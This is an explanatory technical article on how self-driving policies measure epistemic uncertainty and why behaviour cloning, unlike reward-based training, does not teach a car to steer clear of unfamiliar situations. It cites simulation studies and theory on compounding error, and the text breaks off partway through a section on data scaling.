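# Imitation Learning and Reinforcement Learning for Teaching Self-Driving Cars to Avoid Uncertain Situations

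## What an uncertain region is and how a driving system measures it

A learned driving system controls a car's steering, acceleration and braking with a model, usually a neural network, that engineers have fitted to data instead of writing its rules by hand. It drives well in the kinds of traffic its training data covered and less dependably elsewhere. Recognising an unfamiliar situation is therefore useful, but the car is often already in the situation by the time the system recognises it, so avoiding it requires decisions some seconds earlier. Engineers train driving systems mainly by imitation learning, which copies recorded driving, and by reinforcement learning, which improves driving through trial and reward. The two methods differ in how much they can teach about those earlier decisions.

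The policy is the learned rule that maps what the car observes to what it does. The state is the complete situation at one moment, including the position and speed of every road user, the shape of the road and the grip of its surface. A car receives only camera images, laser range readings (lidar) and measurements of its own motion, which never capture the full state. *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Abouelazm, Klingebiel and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats driving as a decision problem in which a hidden state produces each observation and the policy has to act on the observation alone.

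Demonstrations are recordings of driving, by a person or an expert program, for a learner to copy. An expert program can use information that the learner lacks. *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Wintel, Høeg and colleagues, 2025) takes its demonstrations from a rule-based driver that reads the positions of obstacles directly from the CARLA driving simulator. The planner that learns from them has only a camera, lidar, its speed and the next point on the route.

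Behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, uses supervised training to predict the demonstrator's action from the observation. In reinforcement learning, the policy acts, receives a numerical reward for what follows, and learns to collect more reward over time. Training or testing is closed loop when the policy's own actions determine what it observes next. In a closed-loop test, a policy that drifts half a metre towards the kerb has to continue from there, whereas a comparison with a fixed recording puts it back in the middle of the lane at every frame.

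### Missing data, noise and hidden facts

A policy trained only on motorway images still outputs a steering angle when given a picture of a dirt track, and the angle alone does not show that the training data held no such picture (Michelmore, Kwiatkowska and Gal, 2018, *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control*). This example illustrates epistemic uncertainty, which arises from a lack of relevant training data and which more data could remove. It is low where training points lie close together and higher where they are sparse, as Valdenegro-Toro (2026) explains in his lecture notes, *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*. He shows a model that has learnt a sine wave from points between −π and π. Outside that interval, its predictions go wrong and its estimated uncertainty grows.

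Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or chance in the world, and more data of the same kind does not remove it. *Concrete Problems for Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (McAllister, Gal and colleagues, 2017) gives over-exposed images as an example. When a low sun bleaches the camera image, training on more bleached images does not make it easier to read. Human choice also creates this uncertainty in recorded driving. If half of the demonstrators overtake a cyclist before a junction and half wait behind, the policy cannot learn from any number of recordings which the next driver would do.

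A pedestrian behind a parked van fits neither description well. Whether someone is standing there is not a matter of chance, and the policy may have passed thousands of parked vans in training, but the camera cannot see the spot. Abouelazm and colleagues classify a similar case, an occluded intersection, as aleatoric uncertainty because prior experience does not reveal what is behind the obstruction. That is reasonable for a passive predictor, but a car can sometimes roll forward and look. Doing so does not reduce random sensor noise, so hidden facts are worth treating separately from it.

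An uncertain region is the set of situations s in which the model's estimated epistemic uncertainty, u(s), exceeds some threshold c. The region depends on the model and its training data, so the same roundabout may lie inside it for a policy trained in a city of right-angled crossings and well outside it for one trained in Milton Keynes, which has many roundabouts. High uncertainty is also different from danger. An empty road with oddly coloured lane markings can be unfamiliar but harmless, while a busy crossing can be dangerous even when the training data includes many like it.

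More data does not always remove epistemic uncertainty, as *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves with a small example. All training examples come from place A, where the label is a fair coin toss. At place B, the label depends on a hidden switch that has no effect at A. A million more examples from A leave the label at B as uncertain as before, while one example from B removes the uncertainty. Similarly, a thousand more hours of driving on dry roads may barely improve predictions on ice. Somebody has to drive on ice and record it, and where nobody can, the remaining option is to keep the car off the ice.

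### Ensembles and dropout

A network that outputs a single steering angle doesn't indicate how reliable that angle is. Outputting probabilities over many possible angles doesn't fully solve this, because Michelmore and colleagues warn that one pass through a standard network can produce a high probability even for an input far from all the training data. The usual remedy is to obtain several predictions for the same scene and measure how much they differ.

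To build an ensemble, engineers take one network design and make M copies with different random starting weights. They train every copy on the same demonstrations, often shuffled into a different order. While the car drives, all M copies receive the same observation and each returns its own action. On scenes that the data covered well, training has pulled the copies towards nearly the same answer. On other scenes little in the training fixed the answer, and differences left over from the random starts show up in the outputs. *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026), an engineering study that applied ten such networks to simulated bumper impacts, gives the usual formulas. With fₘ(x) for the output of network m on input x, the mean and the variance are:

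μ(x) = (1/M) Σₘ fₘ(x)

σ²(x) = (1/M) Σₘ (fₘ(x) − μ(x))²

The variance is a measure of ensemble disagreement. Its price is M complete training runs, and M networks to run in the car.

Dropout sampling needs only one network. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random share of the network's units at every step, so that the network does not come to depend on just a few of them. Engineers normally disable it once training ends. *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* (2026) describes a method that Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani introduced in 2016, which leaves dropout on after training. The software feeds the same image through the network many times with a different random set of units switched off each time, so the outputs differ. The two formulas above then apply to the outputs of these passes instead of the outputs of separate networks.

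An invented example with five models shows what the variance adds to the mean. The numbers are steering angles in degrees, with left negative.

| Scene | Five predictions | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle bend, common in the data | 2, 2, 3, 2, 1 | 2 | 0.4 |
| Object in the lane, absent from the data | −20, 15, 0, 20, −15 | 0 | 250 |

On the bend, the models' steering angles agree to within about a degree, and their mean is a sensible command. In the second scene, four of the five models output a swerve of 15 degrees or more, some to the left and some to the right. Either direction might be safe, but the mean steers the car straight into the object. The mean alone looks like a confident command to drive straight, so the system needs the variance, which is 250 here, to detect the disagreement.

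Low variance does not guarantee a good action, though. Suppose the demonstrations do contain this object, and drivers passed it on the left half the time and on the right half the time. Networks that minimise squared error all learn the average of the two actions, which is again zero, so the five models give nearly identical outputs and the car still hits the object.

Networks that output probabilities over a list of actions avoid that trap, because they can put half the probability on each side. For them the common measure is mutual information. It builds on entropy, H[p] = −Σₐ p(a) log p(a), which is zero when one action has all the probability and largest when all actions are equally likely. With pₘ for the probabilities from network, or dropout pass, m:

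I(x) = H[(1/M) Σₘ pₘ] − (1/M) Σₘ H[pₘ]

The first term is the entropy of the averaged prediction, and the second is the average entropy of the separate predictions. Suppose four models each predict whether to go left or right. If every model gives each action a probability of one half, both terms equal one bit, and the mutual information is zero because the predictions are identical. If two models give left a probability of one and the other two give right a probability of one, the averaged prediction is still one half for each action, but each model's own entropy is zero, so the mutual information is one bit. The familiar object with two good ways around it should give the first result, and the unfamiliar object should give something closer to the second.

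Uncertainty in steering angles can be split similarly when each network outputs a variance along with its prediction. *Prediction uncertainty-aware planning using deep ensembles and trajectory optimisation* (2025) takes the mean of those variances as the aleatoric part and the variance of the networks' mean predictions as the epistemic part.

In trained networks, the two kinds of uncertainty don't separate as cleanly as this algebra suggests. *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) found that neither the entropy-based split nor a common alternative separated them. *Position* (2025), a position paper on language-model agents, describes an ensemble for classifying photographs in which the two estimates were almost perfectly correlated. That result comes from photographs, but the warning also applies to driving. A car that avoids high "epistemic" readings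 may partly be avoiding glare, or junctions where the demonstrators drove differently from one another.

### How well the estimates predict bad driving

Michelmore and colleagues ran an early test in Udacity's driving simulator in 2018. They adapted PilotNet, an Nvidia network that turns front-camera images directly into steering, and trained two versions on 24,496 images. One version output the steering angle as a number, and the other chose among 200 quarter-degree intervals. They ran every image through the network 128 times with dropout on, and an ordinary desktop computer could do this at the simulator's six frames per second. The car travelled at about 15 miles per hour.

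They first labelled 200 images by hand according to whether the predicted angle would keep the car on the road, then tested whether uncertainty was higher for the unsafe ones. They scored each measure by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a random unsafe case gets a higher uncertainty than a random safe one. Guessing scores 0.5. The variance of the numerical network scored 0.64, and mutual information in the interval-choosing network scored 0.77, the best of the measures. Mutual information was also the best signal of actual crashes, and it worked best about three seconds ahead. With the threshold they chose for three seconds, it flagged 73% of the moments that preceded a crash and 28% of those that preceded normal driving.

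Three seconds is enough time to act. But the better network crashed at most about once a lap, so a signal that fires at more than a quarter of harmless moments would produce mostly false alarms. The networks also drove in the simulator that had supplied their training images, so the crashes may not have happened anywhere unfamiliar. The experiment established a link between disagreement and error. A later simulator comparison, *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024), reported better results for ensembles, which detected most misbehaviours without any false alarms, even with few models.

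Marvi, Schmidt and colleagues ran the largest of these tests in *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* (2026). They measured dropout uncertainty over about 113,000 simulated drives on 10,000 maps held back from training. Their measure adds the mutual information of the action probabilities to the spread of the network's estimates of future reward. They sorted the drives into ten equal groups by uncertainty and counted collisions, departures from the road and failures to finish. The combined failure rate rose steadily from 1.01% in the least uncertain group to 14.96% in the most uncertain. They also fitted a simple curve on 1,000 training maps to predict the probability of failure from uncertainty. Its predictions differed from the observed rates by 1.4 percentage points on average.

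This is good evidence that the estimate ranks situations by difficulty, but weaker evidence about unfamiliar situations, because the held-back maps came from the same Waymo dataset as the training maps. The policy had also learnt by reinforcement learning, driving among copies of itself, not from demonstrations. About 85% of the drives in the most uncertain group ended without failure, so a rule that stopped the car in all of them would usually stop it unnecessarily. When Marvi and colleagues added dropout to their baseline policy and changed nothing else, the share of drives that reached the goal without a collision fell from 99.29% to 98.50%.

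In *SRP*, Liang, Lou and colleagues (2026) start from the fact that a scene can be unusual without being about to go wrong. They tested how well warning systems could predict a collision, traffic violation or departure from the route within the next two seconds, using three driving models in closed loop. On one of the models, two existing methods that use the car's plan and the predicted traffic around it scored AUCs of 0.570 and 0.496, where 0.5 is chance. A monitor they trained on that model's own recorded failures reached 0.833. None of the methods used dropout or an ensemble, so the results do not rank those techniques. They do show that a plausible risk signal can perform poorly when a policy is driving for itself, and that the better signal needed recorded failures to learn from.

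A more serious problem with ensembles is that their networks can agree about a place from which they have no data. Young trained groups of eight small networks on a noisy version of the two-place problem, in which the true epistemic uncertainty at B stays at 0.368 (in natural-log units) however long training lasts. Disagreement among the networks fell from 0.231 to 0.00035 because all eight converged on the same hedged prediction.

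That collapse requires a training procedure that determines the prediction even where there is no data. An ensemble trained once on a fixed dataset is closer to another case, which Young works out for linear models. In that case, disagreement grows with the part of an input that lies outside the span of the training inputs, and under a standard assumption the true uncertainty grows in the same proportion. But the scale of the disagreement depends on how large the random starting weights were. By this analysis, disagreement can rank scenes usefully, but its absolute size means little until someone checks it against real outcomes, as Marvi and colleagues did with their fitted curve.

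### What the decision needs to receive

An uncertainty estimate affects the driving only if a later part of the system uses it. McAllister and colleagues argued this in 2017 for cars whose software runs in stages. Perception identifies objects, prediction forecasts their movement, and a decision stage plans the car's own movement. They cite the first fatal crash of an assisted driving system, in which perception confused the white side of a trailer with bright sky and the error carried through to the decision stage.

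They propose that each stage pass on probabilities instead of a single best guess. In their example, an oncoming car is about to turn across the self-driving car's path, but the perception stage misses its indicator and the fact that it is in the turning lane. With only perception's best guess, the prediction stage has no basis for predicting a turn. If perception also passes on its uncertainty, the prediction stage can assign the turn some probability, and the decision layer can weigh that against the delay from slowing down. If a collision is a thousand times as bad as a short delay, braking is the better choice whenever the probability of a collision is above one in a thousand, even though the oncoming car is far more likely to go straight.

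The turning car is a thought experiment, not a test result. McAllister and colleagues also doubted that ensembles suit this purpose, since the uncertainties of separate ensembles do not necessarily combine into a meaningful total. A policy that goes straight from camera image to steering angle presents a different difficulty because it has no separate decision layer to receive the uncertainty estimate. The estimate has to enter through a rule or planner on top of the policy, or through the policy's training objective.

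### Detecting, reacting, recovering and avoiding

A car on a two-lane road is approaching roadworks with temporary markings unlike any in the demonstrations it learned from. An ordinary side road two hundred metres before the roadworks leads to the same destination.

The system detects uncertainty if the ensemble's disagreement rises as the cones come into view, even if nothing else changes. The crash signal of Michelmore and colleagues and the failure ranking of Marvi and colleagues are examples of detection. The system reacts if it brakes because the disagreement is high. Wintel and colleagues tested a planner that generates 128 candidate paths and stops the car when the paths differ too much in speed. This rule raised the planner's driving score by 1.7% on one benchmark. The system recovers if it gets back to familiar situations after leaving them, for instance by returning to the lane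 after the temporary markings have led the car half out of it. *Mimir* (2025) reports that earlier work on ensembles of driving planners helped with recovery but required training several models.

In active avoidance, the car takes the side road while the models still agree about everything in view, so that it does not enter the uncertain region at all. Uncertainty is still low at that point, so measuring it cannot prompt the turn. The system needs to estimate how uncertain it will be later if it goes straight and if it turns.

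Avoidance therefore has to be measured by how often the car enters uncertain regions in closed loop and how long it stays in them, compared with the same policy trained without regard to uncertainty on the same routes. A high AUC shows only detection, and fewer collisions could also come from reaction or recovery, since the car may have driven into the roadworks and braked there. The comparison must also count completed journeys. McAllister and colleagues observe that a car which minimised only its risk of collision would never move, and a car which minimised only its uncertainty could also stay parked. Finally, the test should use a different measure of uncertainty from the one that shaped the policy. Otherwise, a policy that has learnt to seek out places where the ensemble's members agree but are wrong will pass.

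## Why copying drivers does not teach a car to avoid its own uncertainty

To turn off before the roadworks, a policy has to choose the side road while everything in view is still familiar. Behaviour cloning trains a policy on drivers' past decisions, and some drivers surely turned off early for good reasons. But cloning scores the policy only on how closely it matches those decisions, so the score does not depend on whether the car is heading for a region where the policy is uncertain.

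### What the cloning loss contains

A loss is the number that training makes as small as possible. Suppose the demonstrations contain N recorded moments, with observation oᵢ and recorded action aᵢ at moment i. The behaviour cloning loss is:

L(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ ℓ(π_θ(oᵢ), aᵢ)

Here π_θ is the policy, θ stands for the adjustable weights of its network, and ℓ measures how far the policy's action is from the recorded one. Kieto (2026), in *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA*, trained a small policy this way with:

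ℓ = H(throttle error) + H(brake error) + (steering error)²

H is the Huber loss, which equals half the square of any error up to one and grows more slowly after that. If the driver used a throttle of 0.3 and a steering value of 0.10, and the policy outputs 0.4 and 0.05 with the brake correct, the loss is 0.005 + 0.0025 = 0.0075. The loss is the same whether the car is on an empty road or beside a lorry.

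The formula has no term for the state that an action leads to. Kieto's policy receives five consecutive frames at a time, which cover a quarter of a second of driving. Shuffling all 236,882 of these windows would not change the loss, even though it would erase the order in which they occurred.

The formula also doesn't mark any action as bad, because it treats every recorded action as a target. Ordinary recordings contain few crashes, but if an unlabelled one got into the data, training would push the policy to repeat it.

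The drivers' data also lacks the learner's uncertainty. The drivers could not have supplied it, because the estimate u(s) exists only after engineers have collected the whole dataset and trained on it. A driver recorded in March could not have been reacting to disagreement among networks trained in June. If the engineers retrain in July with more data, u(s) changes at the same bend, but the recorded action there does not.

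Adding the uncertainty u(oᵢ) to the loss would not change what the policy learns, because the recorded observations are fixed and their uncertainty, as measured by a separate ensemble, does not depend on what the policy does. The loss would need to measure uncertainty in the states that the policy's own actions would produce, but the recordings do not show what would have happened after a different action.

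The loss also makes it easy for a policy to neglect early decisions. Most moments of driving are uneventful, and only 2% of Kieto's windows contain any braking. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) describes a camera-only policy trained on about 1,800 hours of public recordings. The paper explains that a car's present speed predicts most of its future speed, so a policy can achieve a low loss by keeping its speed. The policy then usually brakes too late when the car ahead slows down.

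In *DriveMLP*, Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of including later states in training. They trained two copies of one network design on recorded human driving. One learnt by behaviour cloning. The other drove in a simulator that replayed the surrounding traffic, and its reward at each step fell as its position and speed departed from the human driver's. On a standard nuPlan test in which other cars respond to the policy, the cloned copy scored 32.36 out of 100 and the copy trained in the simulator scored 86.51.

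That is a very large gain from training a policy on the results of its own actions. But the reward still has no term for uncertainty. If the human driver went through an odd layout, the policy gets the highest reward by doing the same, even when there is little data on that layout.

### A junction with two routes

A hypothetical example can separate the choice of route from errors in copying it. Two routes lead from a junction to the same destination. The dataset contains ten recordings of drivers going through the junction, and nine of the ten drivers took route A.

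Route A has an unusual layout, with a tram track that cuts diagonally across the lane. People find it easy to drive, but those nine passes are the dataset's only recordings of anything like it. Route B is an ordinary suburban road. Only one of the ten drivers took it, but the dataset holds thousands of recordings of similar roads. The last column of the table gives the ensemble's uncertainty summed over every state along the route.

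| Route | Recorded drivers | Time | Summed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, odd layout | 9 of 10 | 30 seconds | 4 |
| B, ordinary road | 1 of 10 | 40 seconds | 0.5 |

Suppose the policy outputs a probability p for A and 1 − p for B, and training uses the log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the policy gives to the recorded action. At this junction the loss is:

L(p) = −(9 ln p + ln(1 − p)) / 10

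The loss is smallest where 9/p equals 1/(1 − p), which gives p = 0.9. A policy that samples its route from these probabilities takes A about 90% of the time, while one that always picks the more probable route takes A every time.

The calculation used neither the times nor the uncertainties. If the summed uncertainty on A were 400 instead of 4, p would still be 0.9. It would also stay at 0.9 if another 990 drivers split in the same proportions, even though the uncertainty on A would have fallen considerably. Reinforcement learning can give a different answer if its reward includes a penalty for uncertainty.

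Training with squared error would average the two routes, just as it averages two ways round an object. KE:SAI describes how the averaged path at a fork runs between the lanes. To avoid this, it uses a diffusion planner, a network that turns random noise into a path step by step and can commit to one of several recorded options. The planner does not change which option the drivers preferred, so at this junction a good one would commit to A nine times in ten.

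As at the roadworks, the ensemble's disagreement may not rise until the tram track comes into view, after the choice of route.

### When the expert knows more than the car

The drivers at the junction had skill that the learner lacked. An expert can also have information that the car's sensors never receive, as expert programs in simulators often do.

Suppose a parked van hides the pavement from a car's cameras, but the expert program the car learns from can see through it. In 99 of 100 passes, nobody is there and the expert drives by at 50 km/h. In the remaining pass, a pedestrian is about to step out and the expert has already slowed to 10 km/h. The camera images are alike in all 100 passes until the pedestrian appears, so a policy that minimises squared error learns the average speed, 49.6 km/h. A sensible driver who could not see behind the van might pass it at 30 km/h every time, but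 no recording contains that speed because the expert never needed it.

An expert that acts on the full state s takes the action π*(s), while the learner has only the observation o. Under squared error, the learner's best output is the average of π*(s) over all the states that look like o. This average differs from the caution a driver would need with only o, and more demonstrations from this expert would not teach the learner that caution.

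In *LEAD*, Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025) tested how much this gap harms the learner's driving. They started from PDM-Lite, a rule-based expert for CARLA, and removed some of its privileged information. The new expert ignores road users outside the learner's camera view and accounts for weather and time of day when judging what the camera could show. It brakes for visible hazards nearby without relying on their exact speed and acceleration. It slows down at night and in heavy rain, and it treats other vehicles as larger than they are when turning across oncoming traffic.

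They then trained the same learner on each expert's driving, with the same amount of data and the same roads. They tested it on Longest6 v2, which has 36 routes of about two kilometres each. The driving score is the share of the route completed, multiplied by a factor that shrinks with every infraction. The learner scored 22.5 when it copied the original expert and 34.1 when it copied the new, more cautious one. On a benchmark of much shorter routes, its score rose only from 83.6 to 84.9. The two experts both scored 73 on Longest6 v2, although the new one completed 93% of the distance and the original completed all of it.

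So an expert can be a better teacher without being a better driver. But the experiment changed several of the expert's habits at once, so it does not isolate the effect of slowing down in rain. A higher driving score also does not show that the learner entered fewer uncertain regions.

The gap can also make a learner too cautious. *Driving Through Ghosts* (Bühler, Gaidon and colleagues, 2020) studies perception systems that report objects that are not there. The expert knows which objects are real, so it drives straight through a false detection but stops when the same detection comes from a real car. The learner therefore receives one observation with two contradictory target actions.

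Bühler and colleagues gave the policy a map of the road seen from above, on which objects appear fainter when the perception system is less confident in them. In CARLA, a policy trained on perfect perception drove about a quarter more slowly once false detections appeared, because it had no way to discount them. A policy trained with false detections and confidence values regained the full speed. It collided in 5% of runs and the slower policy in none, but Bühler and colleagues attach little statistical weight to this difference.

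Uncertainty can thus shape a cloned policy when it is part of the input and the expert's actions vary with it. In Bühler and colleagues' study, low-confidence detections were mostly ghosts, which the expert ignored, so the policy learnt to ignore low-confidence objects. The confidence values applied to noisy detections of familiar kinds of object. The study did not address completely unfamiliar inputs, for which these values may no longer track the errors. Because it copied the expert, the policy also used the confidence values to drive less cautiously.

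An ensemble may not detect the gap at all. In *When Does Adaptive Guidance Help?*, Haklidir (2026) trained a highway driving policy by reinforcement learning while it copied a teacher that had the full state. Five networks predicted the next observation, and the policy was meant to copy the teacher more strongly the more the networks disagreed. In the hardest setting, each neighbouring vehicle had a 50% chance of vanishing from the observation at every step.

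The networks' disagreement stayed low, and the copying fell to its minimum strength within about 3,000 of the 50,000 training steps. A hidden vehicle appeared as zeros in both the networks' inputs and their prediction targets, so the networks could agree on the visible part of the scene without representing the missing part. A fixed schedule that gradually reduced the copying and ignored uncertainty did better, with an average return of 116.5 against 89.2 over three training runs.

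Haklidir proposes training the ensemble to predict the full state, which the simulator can provide, but has not tested this. The vehicles in the experiment also vanished independently at each step, whereas a parked van hides the same stretch of pavement for several seconds. The finding still limits how useful u(s) is in the van example, because five networks that have all learnt to pass vans at 49.6 km/h will agree.

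### How small mistakes carry the car into unfamiliar states

Policies trained to copy drivers make mistakes that take them into situations the drivers never encountered. A perfect copy would spend most of its time in situations where data is plentiful, because it would encounter each kind of situation as often as the drivers did.

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the resulting cost can grow with the square of the drive's length. Let a drive consist of T decisions, each with a cost between 0 and 1. Let εₜ be the probability that the policy chooses a different action from the expert at step t, measured in the states that the expert reaches, and let ε be the average of εₜ over the drive. Let J(π) be the expected total cost of policy π, and let π* be the expert's policy.

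Up to its first mistake, the policy has done exactly what the expert would have done, so it is still in one of the expert's states. The probability that the first mistake falls at step t is therefore at most εₜ. After that, the policy may be somewhere the demonstrations never went, and the training loss puts no limit on how it behaves there. In the worst case it pays the full cost of 1 at that step and at every step that remains, T − t + 1 in all. Adding up the possibilities gives:

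J(π) − J(π*) ≤ Σₜ εₜ (T − t + 1) ≤ T Σₜ εₜ = T²ε

One factor of T comes from the number of steps at which the first mistake can happen, and the other from the number of later steps at which it can lead to more errors.

Kieto's policy makes 20 decisions a second, so a one-minute drive has T = 1,200. Suppose a policy differs from the expert once in 10,000 decisions. The expected number of mistakes in states the expert visits is 0.12 per drive, but the bound on the extra cost is 144, or 12% of the largest possible total cost. For a two-minute drive, the bound is 576, four times as much.

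The bound describes the worst case, which some problems reach, as *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) explains. The paper also shows when the extra cost grows more slowly. It is at most kTε, where k is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If a car that drifts can get back to its lane within a second, k is about 20 and the one-minute figure drops from 144 to 2.4.

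The error rate ε has to be measured in the states that the policy itself visits. Behaviour cloning measures it in the expert's states and gives no guarantee about the others, so the DAgger method asks the expert for the right action in states that the policy has reached.

Compounding error and the junction are separate problems. The bound compares the policy with the expert, and a policy that takes route A has not departed from the expert. Its problems start in the odd layout, where it has little training data, and they may barely affect the average error. Suppose the layout takes ten seconds to cross. At 20 frames a second, nine passes supply 1,800 frames, less than 1% of a dataset the size of Kieto's. A policy that chose wrongly in one of every ten of those frames and nowhere else would have an average error below one in a thousand, but would make about 20 mistakes each time it crossed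 the tram track.

### Later theory on compounding error

The square law was for years the standard argument against cloning. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that part of it comes from the choice of loss and from a loose analysis. The gap between the clone's performance and the expert's is at most T times the probability that the clone departs from the expert at least once during a drive. In the older argument, that probability is at most Tε, and ε is estimated from n recorded drives at roughly (log |Π|)/n, where |Π| is the number of candidate policies that training chooses among. Together these give a bound on the gap of roughly T² (log |Π|)/n.

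With the log loss, the terms for each decision sum to the negative log probability of the whole recorded sequence. Training therefore directly limits the probability of a departure anywhere in the drive to roughly (log |Π|)/n, without the extra factor of T. The cost then grows in proportion to the length of the drive, as T (log |Π|)/n. Loosely, a flaw that appears once in a thousand decisions will appear in almost every recording of several thousand decisions, so fewer long recordings are needed to reveal a flawed policy. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, Foster and colleagues put the rewards on a common scale and found that performance relative to the expert did not worsen as tasks became longer.

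The linear result requires the same network to decide at every step, which is normal in driving. It also requires an expert who always does the same thing in the same state, and a set of candidate policies that includes the expert's own. Human drivers who split nine to one at a junction are not consistent in this way, and Foster and colleagues prove that the quadratic dependence cannot be removed in general for experts who vary. If the expert can see through vans, its policy is not among the candidates, because no policy that acts on camera images can reproduce its choices.

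Steering is continuous, which raises a further difficulty. A policy that outputs 2.01 degrees where the expert chose 2.00 has chosen a different action. If every such difference counts as a mistake, the policy makes one at practically every step, ε is close to 1, and the bound is useless. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that ignoring such small differences is not safe either. They construct control problems in which the expert is smooth and predictable and the system settles down when left alone. Any smooth, deterministic copy can still have an error that grows at least as fast as 1.05 to the power of the number of steps, until it reaches a ceiling. After 100 steps, which is five seconds of Kieto's driving, that factor is about 130.

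The proof uses two systems that respond identically wherever the expert goes and differently elsewhere. Suppose two cars handle alike on the recorded line through a bend but differently half a metre to the side. Out there, the steering corrections that steady one car make the other swerve more. The recordings do not show which car the learner has, so any corrections it learns will be wrong for one of the two. This is a form of epistemic uncertainty, which the copied policy does not account for. The result also applies to offline reinforcement learning when it produces a policy of the same simple kind.

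These are constructed cases, and they do not show that road cars behave so badly. Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that cloning works if the expert's driving varies enough around its usual path. More complex policies can avoid these failures too, for instance through action chunking, in which the policy outputs several actions at once and the car carries them out before the policy receives a new observation. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) proves that in stable systems, long enough chunks keep the accumulated error within a limit that does not depend on the task's length.

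Robot experiments complicate the explanation. In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) tested it on 90 simulated robot-arm tasks, but not on driving. A policy that chose one action at a time, using an observation several steps old, did as well as one that committed to a sequence of actions. They attribute part of the benefit to people's delayed reactions, which make an older observation a better predictor of what a person does.

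These results all concern how closely a learner can imitate its expert. A car that imitated drivers well would accidentally drift into unfamiliar states less often, but it would also follow nine out of ten drivers over the tram track.

### Caution that can be copied

Drivers respond to uncertainty. They slow down in fog, creep forward at blind corners and hang back from a lorry whose driver seems lost. At night, some take the main road to avoid an unlit lane. The recordings capture this behaviour, so a policy that copies it will be cautious even without an uncertainty term in its loss. This is the best objection to the argument so far, and it is right for many ordinary hazards.

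Copying drivers can teach a car caution when the policy can observe the cue and the expert shares the uncertainty. Fog meets both conditions because it is visible in the image and hides the road from driver and camera alike. Drivers slow down when they see fog, so a policy trained to copy them can learn to associate foggy images with low speeds. In *LEAD*, Nguyen and colleagues apply the same principle by designing an expert that slows in darkness and heavy rain, where the learner's cameras would struggle. Their results support this approach for a scripted expert in a simulator, but don't show whether it carries over to human demonstrations.

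By copying cautious drivers, a policy can learn to avoid some situations as well as react carefully to others. For example, a policy that has learnt to take the main road at night, as the recorded drivers did, stays out of the unlit lane. If the policy would also have been uncertain in that lane, it has avoided an uncertain situation, but only because the drivers happened to dislike the same place.

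The reply fails when the driver and the policy are uncertain in different situations. The drivers were confident at the tram track, so their speed and choice of route showed no caution for the policy to copy. A driver may also slow down for a reason outside the image, such as knowing that a school is about to let out, and the policy may then associate the slowdown with the wrong cue. Even with fog, the policy has learnt to respond to the appearance of fog. Whether it also slows down in smoke from a burning field depends on how the network generalises, because its training did not identify poor visibility as the reason for slowing down.

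Giving the policy its own uncertainty as an input, much as Bühler and colleagues did with perception confidence, would not teach it to slow down at the tram track. Engineers could train an ensemble, compute u for every recorded frame, and train a second policy with u as an additional input. But the recorded drivers did not slow down at the track where u was high, so cloning would teach the second policy to keep driving at the recorded speed there despite the high u.

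If the expert is a program, the engineers could also write a rule that makes it slow down, or turn on to route B, wherever the first ensemble was uncertain. A cloned policy could copy that behaviour. But the rule would need a way to predict how uncertain each route will become and to decide whether avoiding that uncertainty is worth ten extra seconds, because cloning does neither. The engineers would also have to revise the demonstrations whenever new data changed u.

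## How the coverage of demonstrations limits imitation, and what extra data changes

Engineers can also deal with the tram track by recording more drivers going over it. With enough recordings, the networks in the ensemble would learn the layout, their disagreement would fall, and the policy would no longer need to avoid the route. How much this approach can achieve depends on coverage, the range of situations and actions that appear in the demonstrations often enough to be useful.

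### What competent driving leaves out

Good drivers rarely drift out of their lane, skid or stop inches from another car, so recordings of their driving contain few examples of these situations or of how to recover from them. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) point out in *HG-DAgger* that experts avoid risky situations when they can, so the data often includes the fewest examples of the most difficult driving.

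Zhong, Sicking and colleagues (2026) measured this gap in *RoG-DAgger* for SimLingo, a camera-based driving model. They used time to collision, which is how long it would take two road users to hit each other if they carried on as they were. Very short times were rare in SimLingo's training data but frequent when it drove itself on Bench2Drive, a set of short CARLA routes. Collisions accounted for about 80% of its failed routes. In one, SimLingo accelerates into a fire engine that is crossing the junction ahead in full view of the camera. Zhong and colleagues think the likely reason is that its training data contained mostly junctions that the expert had crossed without trouble.

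*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) gives a similar explanation for a cloned planner that failed to slow down behind a braking car. The planner's collisions happened at an average of 5.27 metres per second, compared with 1.95 for a version trained by self-play, in which copies of a policy drive among each other in simulation.

### Why more miles mostly repeat what the data already covers

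In *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025) assembled 8,192 hours of driving from more than ten countries. Lane keeping makes up 91.8% of it, turns 5.2% and lane changes 3%. An extra hour with the same mix adds about 55 minutes of lane keeping.

In one study, researchers trained one network design on ten datasets, from 16 hours of recorded driving to the full 8,192. In open-loop tests, which compare the planned path with the recorded one, the error kept falling as data was added, but more and more slowly. The researchers estimate that another 1% improvement would take about 4,000 more hours and a 5% improvement about 273,000. A larger network reached the same error with about 3,000 hours, so network size was part of the limit.

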